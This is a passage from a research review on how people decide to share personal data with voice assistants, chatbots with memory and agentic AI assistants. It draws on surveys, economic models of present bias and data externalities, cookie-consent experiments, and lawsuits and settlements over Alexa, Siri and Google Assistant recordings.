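Many owners were more protective of other people than of themselves. Among those in Malkin's survey who wanted to delete a recording, 13.5% gave a child's voice as a reason and 7.7% mentioned a guest. One parent wrote, "I was kind of shocked to hear my son's voice in the recording."

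But owners' views are a poor guide to what others in the home think. A quarter of the owners in Malkin's survey would have been uncomfortable if others in the household had reviewed their recordings, even though they controlled the device. People without that control might well mind more. Lutz and Newlands found little worry about household members on average, but they warn that abusers have used smart speakers to monitor their partners, and a low average can hide a few people in serious danger. These studies cover guests only through what their hosts said about them.

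### Chatbots with memory and agentic assistants

Research on newer assistants has found similar confusion about what they store. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese chatbot users aged 19 to 27 about ChatGPT's memory. Some believed it lasted only for a single conversation, as it had before OpenAI added the memory feature. Others thought their chats went straight into the model's training data, where other people might be able to access them. A third group thought, more accurately, that the system picks out certain details and stores them separately. Many, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature, admitted they did not know.

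*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that only 84 of 2,050 ChatGPT memories (4%) came from messages with an explicit request, such as the word "remember". A search for such words will miss some indirect requests, but ChatGPT probably saved most of the memories without being asked. People who think a chat is forgotten when they close it have little reason to look for stored memories.

It is less clear how common the mistaken belief is. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) states that most users assume what they disclose stays within one chat, but it takes this from earlier research, and 18 interviews are too few to show what most users assume. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes a study by Malki and colleagues in which few people used chatbots' privacy settings and many misunderstood what opting out of training or deleting data would do. Malkin's team found something similar for smart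 speakers.

People may also adapt to sharing personal data. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), many users of AI companions (chatbots designed for friendship or romance) said they disclosed more as they grew comfortable with them. One was more careful with ChatGPT, so this may not apply to ordinary assistants. People who disclose more may still care about privacy. About a third of the participants in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) said that privacy controls, especially deletion, would let them be more open with a chatbot. Companion users in another small study, *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), liked being remembered but objected when the chatbot brought personal information into an unrelated task.

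There is less evidence on agentic assistants, particularly on what people connect to them and what they refuse to connect. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a study in which Wu and colleagues asked 203 American adults to imagine an assistant in the year 2049 and decide which data it could share with which apps. People differed a great deal, and the same person might share a location for one purpose but not for another. Participants lost nothing by refusing an imaginary assistant, though, so people may well share more with a real one that needs the data to finish a task.

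In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students tried OpenClaw, an agent that can act across files and websites. Beforehand, 14 were worried about the privacy of their files or accounts, but all except one expected the agent to be at least moderately useful. The students worked with made-up files, so the study doesn't show whether they would have let the agent into their own despite any privacy concerns.

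Trust seems to matter for AI agents as it did for smart speakers. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about everyday life and work, people who trusted an AI agent more wanted it to do more for them, and so did people who had already used AI for the same task. The second finding may be because people who were comfortable with AI were more likely to try it, or because trying it made them comfortable.

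Privacy worries may also affect which agent people choose. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) quotes one person who called OpenClaw "the worst privacy nightmare" and another who praised its "Local-first control (your data stays yours)". The second person might choose an agent that keeps data on their own computer because they worry about privacy. A study that only compared users with non-users would miss this.

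These studies are not enough to tell whether worried people avoid agentic assistants or start using them and stop worrying. But most people have not yet connected their email or bank account to one, so researchers could still measure their worries beforehand and ask the same people again a year later.

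## Why a person accepts an assistant one step at a time

Hardly anyone gives an assistant access to everything at once. The woman with the bad knee might connect her calendar to book an appointment, then her email a few weeks later to chase a refund, and her bank account only once she is tired of paying bills by hand. Researchers have explained such decisions in several ways. Some explanations imply that she would choose differently if she knew more about the risks, and others imply that she would not.

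### Weighing benefits against risks

The simplest explanation is the privacy calculus, which Laufer and Wolfe proposed in 1977. It holds that people share personal data when they expect the benefit to outweigh the risk. If a woman would need an hour to find a refund by hand and sees only a slight chance of misuse, she connects her email to the assistant.

*Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) gives the theory some support. Women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health thought chatbots posed a greater privacy risk than other sources, but were generally willing to accept the risk for the benefits. They were reluctant to ask about abortion, though, particularly in states that restrict it, as we would expect if people weigh risks and hold back where the possible harm is greatest.

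The wider evidence is less consistent. Peng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trade-Off*, reviewed 119 studies of the privacy calculus. The drawbacks people expected were significantly related to disclosure in 95 studies, but not in the other 24. Peng and colleagues attribute many of the 24 null results to mismatched measures, such as asking about several kinds of privacy risk and then counting only what people shared with friends. They found a mismatch in 16 of those 24 studies, compared with 25 of the 95 that found a relationship. But their figures for benefits don't fit this explanation. Of the 77 studies in which benefits predicted disclosure, only 20 had matching measures and 34 did not. Also, 71 of the studies measured people's intention or willingness to disclose, while only 32 measured disclosure.

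Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users what they would accept in return for access to their data. On a scale where 50 was neutral and 100 was strong agreement, their willingness to give a chatbot access to their email in return for more personalised answers averaged 16.6. Offering a subscription worth $200 a month raised the average only to 24.7. Yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, and 82% considered their chats sensitive.

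These users may have seen a large risk in sharing email and a small one in chatting about health, which would fit the privacy calculus. But the theory can explain any choice this way unless researchers measure the expected risk separately. The answers were also hypothetical. A premium subscription is an odd reward for access to an inbox, whereas an agent that has to find a referral needs that access to do the job.

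### Present bias

*Present bias* is the tendency to give what happens now extra weight over everything that happens later. Suppose connecting an account brings a benefit of 1 today and an expected loss of 1.5 next year. Someone who weights later losses at 0.6 counts that loss as 0.9, which is less than the benefit, so she accepts. She would refuse if she gave the loss its full weight.

The same person can sincerely say in a survey that she would refuse. If the researcher asks in January about a connection she might make in June, both the benefit and the loss are in the future, so she multiplies both by 0.6. The benefit then counts as 0.6 and the loss as 0.9, so refusing looks better. In June the benefit is immediate and counts in full, so it outweighs the loss, which still counts as 0.9, even though her values and knowledge haven't changed.

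Acquisti (2004), in *Privacy in Electronic Commerce and the Economics of Immediate Gratification*, applied this idea to privacy. Leaving aside ordinary discounting, his model values a choice as

U = u₀ + β(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + …),

where u₀ is what the person gains or loses now, the other terms are later gains and losses, and β is a number between 0 and 1. A β of 1 means no present bias. Acquisti also used the model to show how someone can put off protecting herself indefinitely. In his example β is one half, and both the cost of protection and the expected cost of an intrusion rise over time:

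| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of protecting herself now | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Expected cost of an intrusion in the next period | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| How large that later cost seems to her now | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

Waiting always looks better, so she faces an expected loss of 15 that she could have avoided by giving up 5 at the start. Someone who knows she procrastinates does better, but not perfectly. She foresees that she would put it off again in period 3, so she acts in period 2 and gives up 6. Someone who keeps meaning to review what her assistant can access is in a similar position. The review would take an evening now, and its reward is that something bad doesn't happen later.

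Acquisti says he made these numbers up, and he called for experiments over time to test the theory. Testing it is hard partly because present bias and careful calculation can lead to the same choice. A woman who expects a loss of 0.9 and a woman who expects 1.5 but discounts it will both connect the account. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask people to decide a week ahead and then let them change their minds on the day.

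Cofone's voucher experiment came close to such a test. Few people paid to lock in the private voucher, which counts against the idea that many people know they are present-biased about privacy. People who are present-biased but don't know it would have seen no reason to pay, so they could still be common.

### Missing information

People can't weigh a risk they have never heard of. Acquisti adds that even someone with all the facts would struggle to process them, since she would have to estimate who might obtain her data years from now and what they could combine it with. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) found in *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* that Americans admit they don't understand what companies do with their information. One participant in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* felt they knew too little about how companies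 train AI models to make an informed decision about it.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked participants to pick out the data a task needed and then decide what an imaginary future assistant could share. In a quarter of the permission questions, the researchers deliberately included data the task did not need. Participants let the assistant share this data 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they realised it was not. Despite a warning that the assistant might ask for too much, 97% of participants let it share something unnecessary at least once.

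Knowing what a task needs therefore seems to make a large difference. However, Wu and colleagues did not randomly assign who knew, so some of the gap may exist because careful people are better at spotting a needless request. *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026) describes an interviewee who used ChatGPT much less, kept to generic questions and stopped logging in after learning that other people's ChatGPT conversations had turned up on Google.

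*The Tradeoff Fallacy*, by Turow, Hennessy and Draper, reports a 2015 American survey in which people who knew more about how marketers can use personal data were more likely to accept a discount in exchange for theirs. Keen bargain hunters may learn more about marketing, which could explain the link. Still, if ignorance were the main reason people accept, the best-informed should have accepted least.

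### Default settings

A *default* is whatever happens if the user does nothing. People may keep it because changing it takes effort, because they don't notice it, or because they take it as a recommendation.

In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) tested defaults in two experiments. They told 228 people that the study was about first impressions of eight news websites. Each site opened with a request to allow tracking, and the request mentioned no benefit from agreeing. Some sites preselected "Agree", some highlighted it in blue, and some hid the option to refuse behind a "Manage options" button. Most people agreed on every site, whatever the design. When asked how much they had thought about each decision, their answers averaged 21 out of 100.

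The second experiment, with 255 people, reversed the designs to favour privacy. Preselecting the option to refuse, or hiding the option to agree behind an extra step, made more people refuse. Graßl and colleagues suggest that people agree out of habit, which would explain why designs that encouraged agreement had changed little before. This fits poorly with the privacy calculus, which predicts that people will refuse when agreeing has a drawback and no benefit. However, participants may have assumed that a site would work badly if they refused, and they had been told to concentrate on something else.

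*Designing Consent* measured the same effect on real websites. Hiding the "reject all" button cut rejections by 9.4 percentage points when people browsed normally, and by 17.8 points on sites the researchers had asked them to visit. Changing the order or colour of the buttons had little effect. Many people closed the banner without choosing, and 52.2% of participants believed that this rejected cookies, though most American sites treat it as acceptance. On those sites, people who closed the banner with that belief accepted cookies by default without knowing it.

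Strict defaults could reduce acceptance much further. The field study in *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) estimated that fewer than 0.1% of users would actively agree to third-party cookies if websites left them off by default and asked about each purpose separately. Many more people would probably turn on a connector, because an assistant can do something they notice, such as finding a lost refund, while third-party cookies do almost nothing that a visitor can see.

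People also change defaults that get in their way. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks for approval of every action by default. Experienced users increasingly let it run without asking, according to Anthropic's text in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). This may be because cautious people stopped using it and more trusting people stayed. But if individual users did change the setting, a protective default is likely to last longest when it rarely interrupts them.

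### Trust in a familiar company

Someone who can't check what a company does with her data may instead assume that it will behave reasonably, because she has used its products for years and it has a reputation to lose. *Designing Consent* found that people were more likely to share data with popular or familiar websites. Similarly, in Liao's survey, trust was associated with openness to buying a smart speaker.

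Familiarity can matter for other reasons, though. People may accept cookies on a site they use often because they want it to work properly. One user interviewed about generative AI tried the same prompt on several services and kept the one with the best answers. That shows trust in the company's competence, but not necessarily in how it handles data.

Tran and colleagues found no sign that the recipient mattered when they showed each participant 30 short scenarios in which someone obtained the participant's ChatGPT conversations. People found this no more acceptable when the recipient was a hospital or a university researcher than when it was a big technology company or an insurer. Whether the user had been asked first changed acceptability by only about 4 points out of 100. On average, participants doubted that their chats would stay private, but they used ChatGPT anyway. Because the scenarios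 named types of organisation rather than brands, and the conversations had always been passed on, they don't show whether people would rather give their email to Google than to an unfamiliar start-up.

### Resignation

A person may also accept an assistant because she thinks refusing is pointless. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow define *digital resignation* as the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They consider it a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it. In an interview published by the University of Sydney, Draper added that feeling powerless can discourage people from acting, alone or together, whether or not companies intend this.

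The best-known evidence is *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, a survey of Americans. More than half of respondents did not want to lose control over their information but believed they already had, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans resigned to giving up personal data, study finds*. Most also disagreed that exchanging data for discounts was a fair deal. Turow and colleagues concluded that many people who seem to be trading their data have given up on controlling it.

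Meta's chatbot shows why someone might give up on protecting their privacy. In October 2025 the company announced that from 16 December it would use conversations with Meta AI to choose advertisements. Roytburg (2025) reported in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* that the only way to opt out was to stop using Meta AI. A Meta privacy manager said that people had already assumed their chats were used for advertising. If she was right, many users had kept using the chatbot despite that assumption, but Meta gave no figures.

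Resignation is hard to detect from behaviour, since resigned and contented people both accept. A single survey can't show that resignation causes acceptance, because people who have already handed over their data may say they had no choice when they find that more comfortable than admitting they didn't think about it. The cookie experiments suggest that many people have not given up entirely. A resigned person has little reason to click "reject all", yet plenty of people did so when the button was easy to see. Perhaps people feel helpless about the data that companies hold on them overall but will still refuse a particular request if refusing is easy.

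### When other people have already shared

A person may lose some of her privacy before she decides anything, because other people's data reveals things about her. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) presents an economic model of this *data externality*, a cost that one person's sharing imposes on others. The model shows how someone who values her privacy highly can rationally sell it for very little.

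Suppose the woman with the bad knee has a sister, and a company would pay 1 for everything it could learn about either of them. The sister values her privacy at 0.5, so she sells. The woman values hers at 2, more than the company would pay. But the sisters are alike, and their data have a correlation of 0.9. In the model, the sister's data gives the company 0.9², or 81%, of what it could learn from the woman's own. Refusing to sell would protect only the other 19%, which is worth 0.19 × 2 = 0.38 to her, so she will sell for 0.38.

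Once one sister has sold her data, it reveals 81% of what there is to know about the other, whose price falls from 0.5 to about 0.1. The company pays less than 0.5 in total for information worth 2 to it, while the sisters lose privacy that they value at 2.5. The company and the sisters together would have been better off by 0.5 if neither sister had sold. In the original example, the correlation is almost 1 and both prices fall almost to zero.

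The sharing would produce a net gain if both sisters valued their privacy at less than 1, though the company would still keep most of that gain. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that competition between companies does not solve the problem and can make it worse.

This is a strong objection to inferring people's preferences from the price of their data, because the low price appears even when everyone is well informed and perfectly rational. It is weaker as an account of how people think. The model assumes that users know what others have shared and how much it reveals. None of the 119 studies that Peng and colleagues reviewed looked at disclosure by other people, so it is unclear how often people reason this way. The effect also depends on the type of data. If the woman's sister connects her own inbox to an assistant, the emails between them are exposed whatever the woman does, but the woman's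 bank balance is not.

### Adding up the connectors

All of these explanations can apply to a single decision. Another problem arises when someone makes a series of decisions and judges each one separately.

Suppose that every connector brings a benefit of 5, and that total harm grows with the square of the number of connectors. One connector then causes a harm of 1, two cause 4, and ten cause 100. This is an assumption for illustration, and nobody has measured the true relationship. Harm would grow this way if each connector caused a harm of 1 by itself and each pair added another 2, because the company could combine what it learned from both.

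| Connectors | Total benefit | Total harm | Harm added by the latest connector | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 15 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 50 | 100 | 19 | −50 |

A user who considers each connector in isolation counts its harm as 1 and its benefit as 5, so she accepts all ten, for a total benefit of 50 and a total harm of 100. A user who counts the harm each new connector adds, given the ones she already has, stops at two or three. The first user judges each connector correctly on its own but leaves out what it reveals in combination with the others.

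Acquisti's theory supports the general idea, though not the exact curve. He argues that the risk of revealing several pieces of data is greater than the sum of the separate risks, because others can link the pieces. He compares this to young smokers, who understand that smoking is dangerous in the long run but not how the small risk of each cigarette builds up.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that harm grows faster than the number of connectors. If harms only added up, ten connectors would cause a harm of 10, and accepting them all would be sensible. Harm might even level off, since a second calendar may reveal little that the first did not. Benefits can also come from combinations. An assistant that can see both a calendar and an inbox can avoid booking over a clinic appointment confirmed by email, which it could not do with only one of them. If each pair of connectors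 also added 2 to the benefit, ten connectors would bring a benefit of 140 against the same harm of 100, and she would be right to accept them. Whether accepting them all is sensible depends largely on whether combining data increases the benefit or the harm faster, and she cannot learn about either from a prompt about one connector.

### Would better information help?

The explanations make different predictions about what would happen if an assistant told people clearly what it would collect and what could go wrong.

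| Explanation | Would clear information change the choice? |
|---|---|
| Privacy calculus | Yes, if it changes the benefit or risk people expect |
| Present bias | Not much, since people already expect the loss and discount it |
| Missing information | Yes |
| Defaults | Only if people notice it and changing the setting is easy |
| Trust in a brand | Yes, if it concerns how the company has behaved |
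| Resignation | No, unless it comes with a way to refuse that works |
| Data externality | No, because other people have still shared |
| Judging connectors separately | Yes, if it describes the combined risk |

The evidence so far suggests that information helps most when it is specific and people get it as they make the decision. Participants in Wu's study shared much less when they could see that a task didn't need the data. General knowledge of marketing did not make Americans refuse discounts, and explanations of privacy trade-offs did not help the MIT students choose a digital wallet. A long privacy policy that few people have time to read is unlikely to do better.

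### What changes with agentic assistants

Several of these pressures are probably stronger with an agentic assistant than with a smart speaker. A speaker can set a timer without seeing email, but an agent has to read the inbox to find a referral. Refusing access means giving up much of the product, which increases the benefit of sharing data in the privacy calculus. Present bias may also matter more, because the request for access often comes in the middle of a task, when the reward for agreeing is seconds away.

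Missing information is harder to fix with an agent than with a phone app. An app can list the data it needs before installation, but Wu and colleagues explain that an agent often works out what it needs only during the task. It could ask each time, but constant questions would defeat the purpose of delegating and might tire people into agreeing. The evidence for such fatigue is mixed. *Designing Consent* randomly showed some people cookie banners up to six times as often as others and found no significant effect on their choices. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), however, software practitioners reported that fatigue and lack of time affected how closely they watched an agent.

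People can also give a standing permission instead of approving each request. In Wu's study, they chose "always share" for about a third of requests. They chose it less often when more was at stake, for 22% of requests about finance compared with 56% of those about entertainment. People who used AI more also shared more, though here too it is unclear which caused which.

Resignation may be a weaker explanation for now, since most people can still refuse an assistant. It could become more important if other services start to assume that everyone has an agent, or if leaving a provider becomes hard.

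Users who stop approving each action may still pay attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new ones, even though they approved fewer steps in advance. This may be sensible for programmers, because they can often undo a bad change to a file. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also cared whether they could reverse an action. When an agent handles personal data, the user can interrupt it before it sends an email, but can't undo the fact that it has read the inbox.

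## What companies did with voice-assistant recordings

People who accept an assistant can rarely check what the company does with their data. Voice assistants have been on sale long enough for regulators, lawyers, reporters and researchers to find out some of what companies did with the data they collected.

The evidence about what companies did with voice-assistant recordings varies in strength. Most of the legal cases ended in a settlement, in which the company pays to end the dispute without admitting wrongdoing. A settlement leaves open whether the allegations were true. Courts have ruled on a few questions, mainly about what Amazon had told its customers. Researchers have measured some practices from outside, and the public learned of others only because workers talked to newspapers.

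### Deletion requests

When someone speaks to Alexa, Amazon stores the request as an audio file and a written transcript. Amazon told users they could delete their voice recordings at any time. In 2023 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Amazon had deleted the files in some places but kept transcripts in others, where it could still use them to develop products. The agency made a similar allegation about location data from the Alexa app. It said Amazon discovered that problem in early 2018, began to correct it in September 2019 and did not have it fully under control until early 2022.

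The case was mainly about children. US law lets companies keep the data of children under 13 only as long as they reasonably need it, and gives parents the right to have it deleted. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, which included their names, birth dates and genders. The government alleged that Amazon kept their recordings indefinitely by default, and kept transcripts even after parents asked it to delete them. The FTC thought these recordings were especially useful for training Alexa because children speak differently from adults.

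Amazon settled for a $25 million civil penalty, or about $31 for each child with a profile. The accompanying court order, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*, requires Amazon to delete child profiles unused for 18 months unless a parent wants to keep them. It also bars Amazon from misleading people about how it keeps, accesses or deletes voice and location data, and from using data to create or improve products after a customer has asked for that data to be deleted.

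Amazon denied breaking the law. It said it kept children's recordings until parents deleted them, both to let parents see how their children used Alexa and to improve the service. It also pointed out that customers could choose not to have recordings saved, or set Alexa to delete them after three or 18 months. This explains why Amazon kept recordings that nobody had asked it to delete, but not why it would keep a transcript after a parent had asked for deletion.

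Alexa users made a similar complaint in a private lawsuit, *Garner v. Amazon*. In its *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington assumed for the sake of argument that Amazon had broken its promise to delete recordings, but still rejected this part of the claim because none of the plaintiffs said they had tried to delete anything. Malkin's survey found that few owners ever do. Incomplete deletion therefore affects a small share of users, though probably the ones who care most.

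### Staff and contractors who listened

Companies pay people to listen to recordings because a person can notice when the software has misheard a request. Many users learned about this from the press. In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon had thousands of workers around the world transcribing Alexa recordings. That July the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings from a contractor, and judged that 153 of them had started without the wake phrase. Later that month the Guardian reported that contractors reviewing Siri recordings regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex.

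The most vivid details came from insiders, but Amazon, Apple and Google all confirmed that people reviewed a small share of recordings, and all three changed their practices within months. Apple and Google suspended the reviews and later resumed them only for users who opted in. Apple also moved the work from contractors to its own employees. Amazon continued the reviews but let users opt out. Many people keep the default setting, so Amazon's users are probably much more likely to have their recordings reviewed than they would be if they had to opt in.

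A lawsuit against Apple followed the Guardian's report, according to ClassAction.org's *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*. The plaintiffs said users had not known that humans were listening, as Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* reports. Amazon had a stronger defence, because the *Garner* court found that its FAQ had mentioned human review since at least 2019.

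People other than reviewers also had access to recordings. The FTC alleged that for at least a year Amazon gave 30,000 employees access to Alexa recordings, and that many of them had no business need for it. The plaintiffs in *Garner* also complained about how many employees had access, but the court rejected this argument because the plaintiffs could not identify any security promise that Amazon had broken.

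The FTC brought a case over video against Ring, the Amazon-owned maker of doorbells and home cameras. Deseret News' *Amazon will pay fines to FTC for alleged child privacy violation* relays a Reuters report that a former Ring employee spied on female customers for months in 2017 through cameras in their bedrooms and bathrooms. Amazon settled the case for $5.8 million and again denied breaking the law.

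### Accidental recordings

A *false wake* happens when a device mistakes another sound for its wake word and starts sending audio to the company. According to evidence in *Garner*, Alexa devices averaged one to three false wakes each per month, or about 1% of all recordings. A device decides about 2.4 million times a month whether it has heard its wake word, and about one in a million of those decisions is a false wake. That implies about 2.4 false wakes a month, which is within the range in *Garner*. If those are 1% of recordings, a typical device makes about 240 recordings a month, or eight a day.

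Amazon called false wakes "exceedingly rare" internally, but it avoided calling them "very rare" in public because most people would eventually experience one. If 100 million Alexa devices are in use and each wakes by mistake once or twice a month, they make at least 100 million accidental recordings a month.

The rate of false wakes also varies widely between homes. The court remarked that a household with someone named Alexa, or with a Lexus, could expect them every day. In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of television shows to several brands of smart speaker and found cases of almost one false wake per hour. Most speakers are exposed to much less talk than that, so this result doesn't contradict Amazon's average, but a speaker beside a television that is always on may record far more than its owner expects.

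Accidental recordings led to the two largest settlements over voice assistants. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California approved Apple's settlement in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (2025) and Google's a year later (Rijo, 2026, *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*). The court's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* defines who could claim from Google.

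| | Siri | Google Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $95 million | $68 million |
| Period | September 2014 to December 2024 | May 2016 to March 2026 |
| Who could claim for a recording | US owners or buyers of a Siri device whose private communications Apple obtained, or shared with others, after an unintended activation | US users, and members of their households, whom Google Assistant recorded after a false wake or whose communications went to outside reviewers |
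| Who could claim for a purchase alone | Nobody | US users who bought a device made by Google |
| Payment | Up to $20 a device, for up to five devices | About $18 to $56 for buyers and $2 to $10 for people recorded |
| Company's position | Admits no wrongdoing | Denies all the allegations |

To claim money from Apple, people had to confirm under oath that Siri had switched on by accident during a conversation they meant to be private, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). People who hadn't noticed Siri recording them could not honestly swear to this. Open Class Actions' *Apple Paid $95 Million Over Siri Secretly Recording You* reports that Apple also agreed to delete the individual Siri recordings it had collected before October 2019.

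Rijo reports that the case against Google included an allegation that devices could start recording not only by mistake but also to gather data for improving speech recognition, or when they heard an alarm or breaking glass. About 1.49 million people claimed a share of the settlement, which is divided in proportion to points. Each buyer receives four points per device, for up to three devices, even if the devices never misheard anything, while each person Google recorded receives one point.

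This odd result probably reflects how strong the legal claims were. Before the settlement, the judge let buyers sue as a group for breach of contract, but refused to let users do so over accidental recordings or human review. The payments are therefore a poor guide to how much harm the recordings did.

### Advertising

There is good evidence that Amazon chooses advertisements using people's requests to Alexa. This is narrower than what many people believe, which is that their devices listen to their conversations for that purpose.

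Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*. They created nine fictional users, each with a new Amazon account, a separate Echo speaker and an interest such as fashion, dating or religion. For each user, software enabled the 50 most-reviewed *skills* (Alexa's equivalent of apps) in the matching category and spoke sample commands to them. A tenth account, used as a control, had an Echo with no skills, and nobody spoke to it.

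The software then visited the same popular websites while logged in to each account. On many sites, advertisers bid to show each visitor an ad as the page loads, and some of the bids are visible in the visitor's browser. Advertisers tend to bid more when they know something about the visitor, so higher bids suggest that they have received information about that visitor.

Enabling the skills made no clear difference to the bids, but talking to them did. The median bid for a thousand views was $0.03 for the control and between $0.057 and $0.156 for the nine other accounts. The difference was statistically significant for six of the nine. The paper's best-known result is that some bids were as much as 30 times higher than the control's average, but those were for the health and fitness account, one of the three without a statistically significant difference overall.

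Iqbal and colleagues compared all nine accounts with a single control account, so if that account happened to attract unusually low bids, every comparison would be misleading. The accounts attracted similar bids before anyone spoke to the skills, which makes this less likely but still possible.

Amazon's own files show more directly that it was using the commands to build advertising profiles, though not very good ones. When the researchers requested the data Amazon held on each account, the files listed fashion and beauty as interests of the fashion account. But Amazon had inferred that the health account was interested in electronics and home improvement, and it returned no interests for six of the nine accounts.

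Amazon then confirmed that if someone asks Alexa to order paper towels or play a song, the record of that purchase or song "may inform relevant ads", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Prevails In Privacy Battle Over Alexa Ad Targeting*. Amazon also said it does not sell data or share Alexa requests with advertising networks. Iqbal and colleagues found 41 outside companies matching their tracking identifiers with Amazon's, and most of the study's accounts attracted higher bids from these companies than from other advertisers. The researchers could not see what information, if any, Amazon passed on about what people had said to their speakers.

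Two Alexa users sued soon after the research appeared. They argued that Amazon had told news outlets it did not use voice recordings for targeted advertising. That could have been literally true, since Amazon could use the record of a purchase without using the audio of the request, but few people would notice the difference. In *Gray v. Amazon.com Inc* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Amazon, holding that its privacy notice made the advertising use clear enough and that the users had not said they knew about the public statements when they bought their devices.

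Iqbal and colleagues had found no clear statement in Amazon's privacy policy or its Alexa pages that the company used Alexa commands to target ads. Amazon added one to the Alexa pages after their research appeared. The court was interpreting a contract, and a judge can find a contract clear even when most customers don't know what it permits.

None of this shows that speakers secretly listen to conversations for advertising. The fictional users all gave Alexa commands, and the researchers never claimed that Amazon was eavesdropping. To test for eavesdropping, someone would have to talk near one speaker about a topic such as camping without using the wake word, keep an identical speaker in silence, and compare the ads linked to each account.

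*Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018) examined more than 17,000 Android apps and found no evidence that any secretly recorded and transmitted sound. The study covered ordinary phone apps, so it provides little evidence about smart speakers. Some users who sued Apple and Google alleged that accidental recordings had led to targeted ads (Fortune, 2025; Insurance Journal, *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million*, 2026), but both cases settled before any court decided whether this was true.

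The belief also isn't needed to explain most uncanny ads. Advertisers can learn a great deal about what people might buy next from their searches and purchases, and a few false wakes a month would add very little.

### The end of local processing

Some Echo devices let US customers keep their voice recordings out of Amazon's cloud. The device transcribed speech itself and sent Amazon only the text. Amazon withdrew this option on 28 March 2025, explaining that it was expanding Alexa with generative AI features that relied on the cloud. These customers can now ask Amazon not to save their recordings, but they can't stop the device from sending them.

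With the setting that deletes a recording straight after Amazon answers a request, nobody can review the recording months later, but customers have to trust Amazon to delete it. The *Garner* and FTC cases were partly about whether Amazon had deleted what it promised to. With the setting that kept audio on the device, customers didn't have to trust Amazon with it.

Amazon's change affected only a few models, and the text those devices sent could also be revealing. The change still matters to people who chose a speaker partly for this option, because Amazon changed the terms after they had paid. Alexa+ also depends on the cloud, so older speakers that switch to it will not regain the option.

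Customers who refuse to have recordings saved also give up *Voice ID*, which recognises who is speaking. Amazon does this by creating a *voiceprint*, a digital model of a person's voice. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect voiceprints, and Alexa users there have sued Amazon, alleging that it didn't. A judge has let the case proceed on behalf of about 1.2 million people (Varona, 2025, *Amazon Alexa Users Win Cert. Of 1.2M-Member BIPA Class*). It had not settled by early October 2026, according to *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025, since updated).

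### What users had agreed to

Users had agreed to some of these practices, at least in the legal sense, but not to others.

| Practice | Main evidence | Had the user agreed? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping adults' recordings indefinitely | Court finding that Amazon disclosed it | Yes, in the terms |
| Keeping transcripts after a deletion request | Settled allegation | No |
| Having people review recordings | Press reports, which the companies confirmed | Doubtful before 2019; more clearly where users later opted in |
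| Spying on Ring customers | Settled allegation | No |
| Recording after a false wake | Figures from a court case; settled allegations | Account holders, according to one court; others in the home, often not |
| Using Alexa commands to target ads | Measurement, which Amazon largely confirmed | Yes, according to a court, though few users may have known |
| Ending local processing | Amazon's announcement | Only by continuing to use the device |

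The "yes" answers depend on terms that many people never read. In 2022 the *Garner* judge ruled that people who had registered an Alexa device had consented to having their conversations recorded, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Alexa Privacy Suit's Registered User Wiretap Claims Axed* (2022) reports. Their remaining claim was that Amazon had described its practices misleadingly. In July 2025 the judge let them pursue it as a nationwide group, according to *Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc*, a page by Labaton Keller Sucharow, one of the law firms suing Amazon. The judge dismissed the claim in March 2026.

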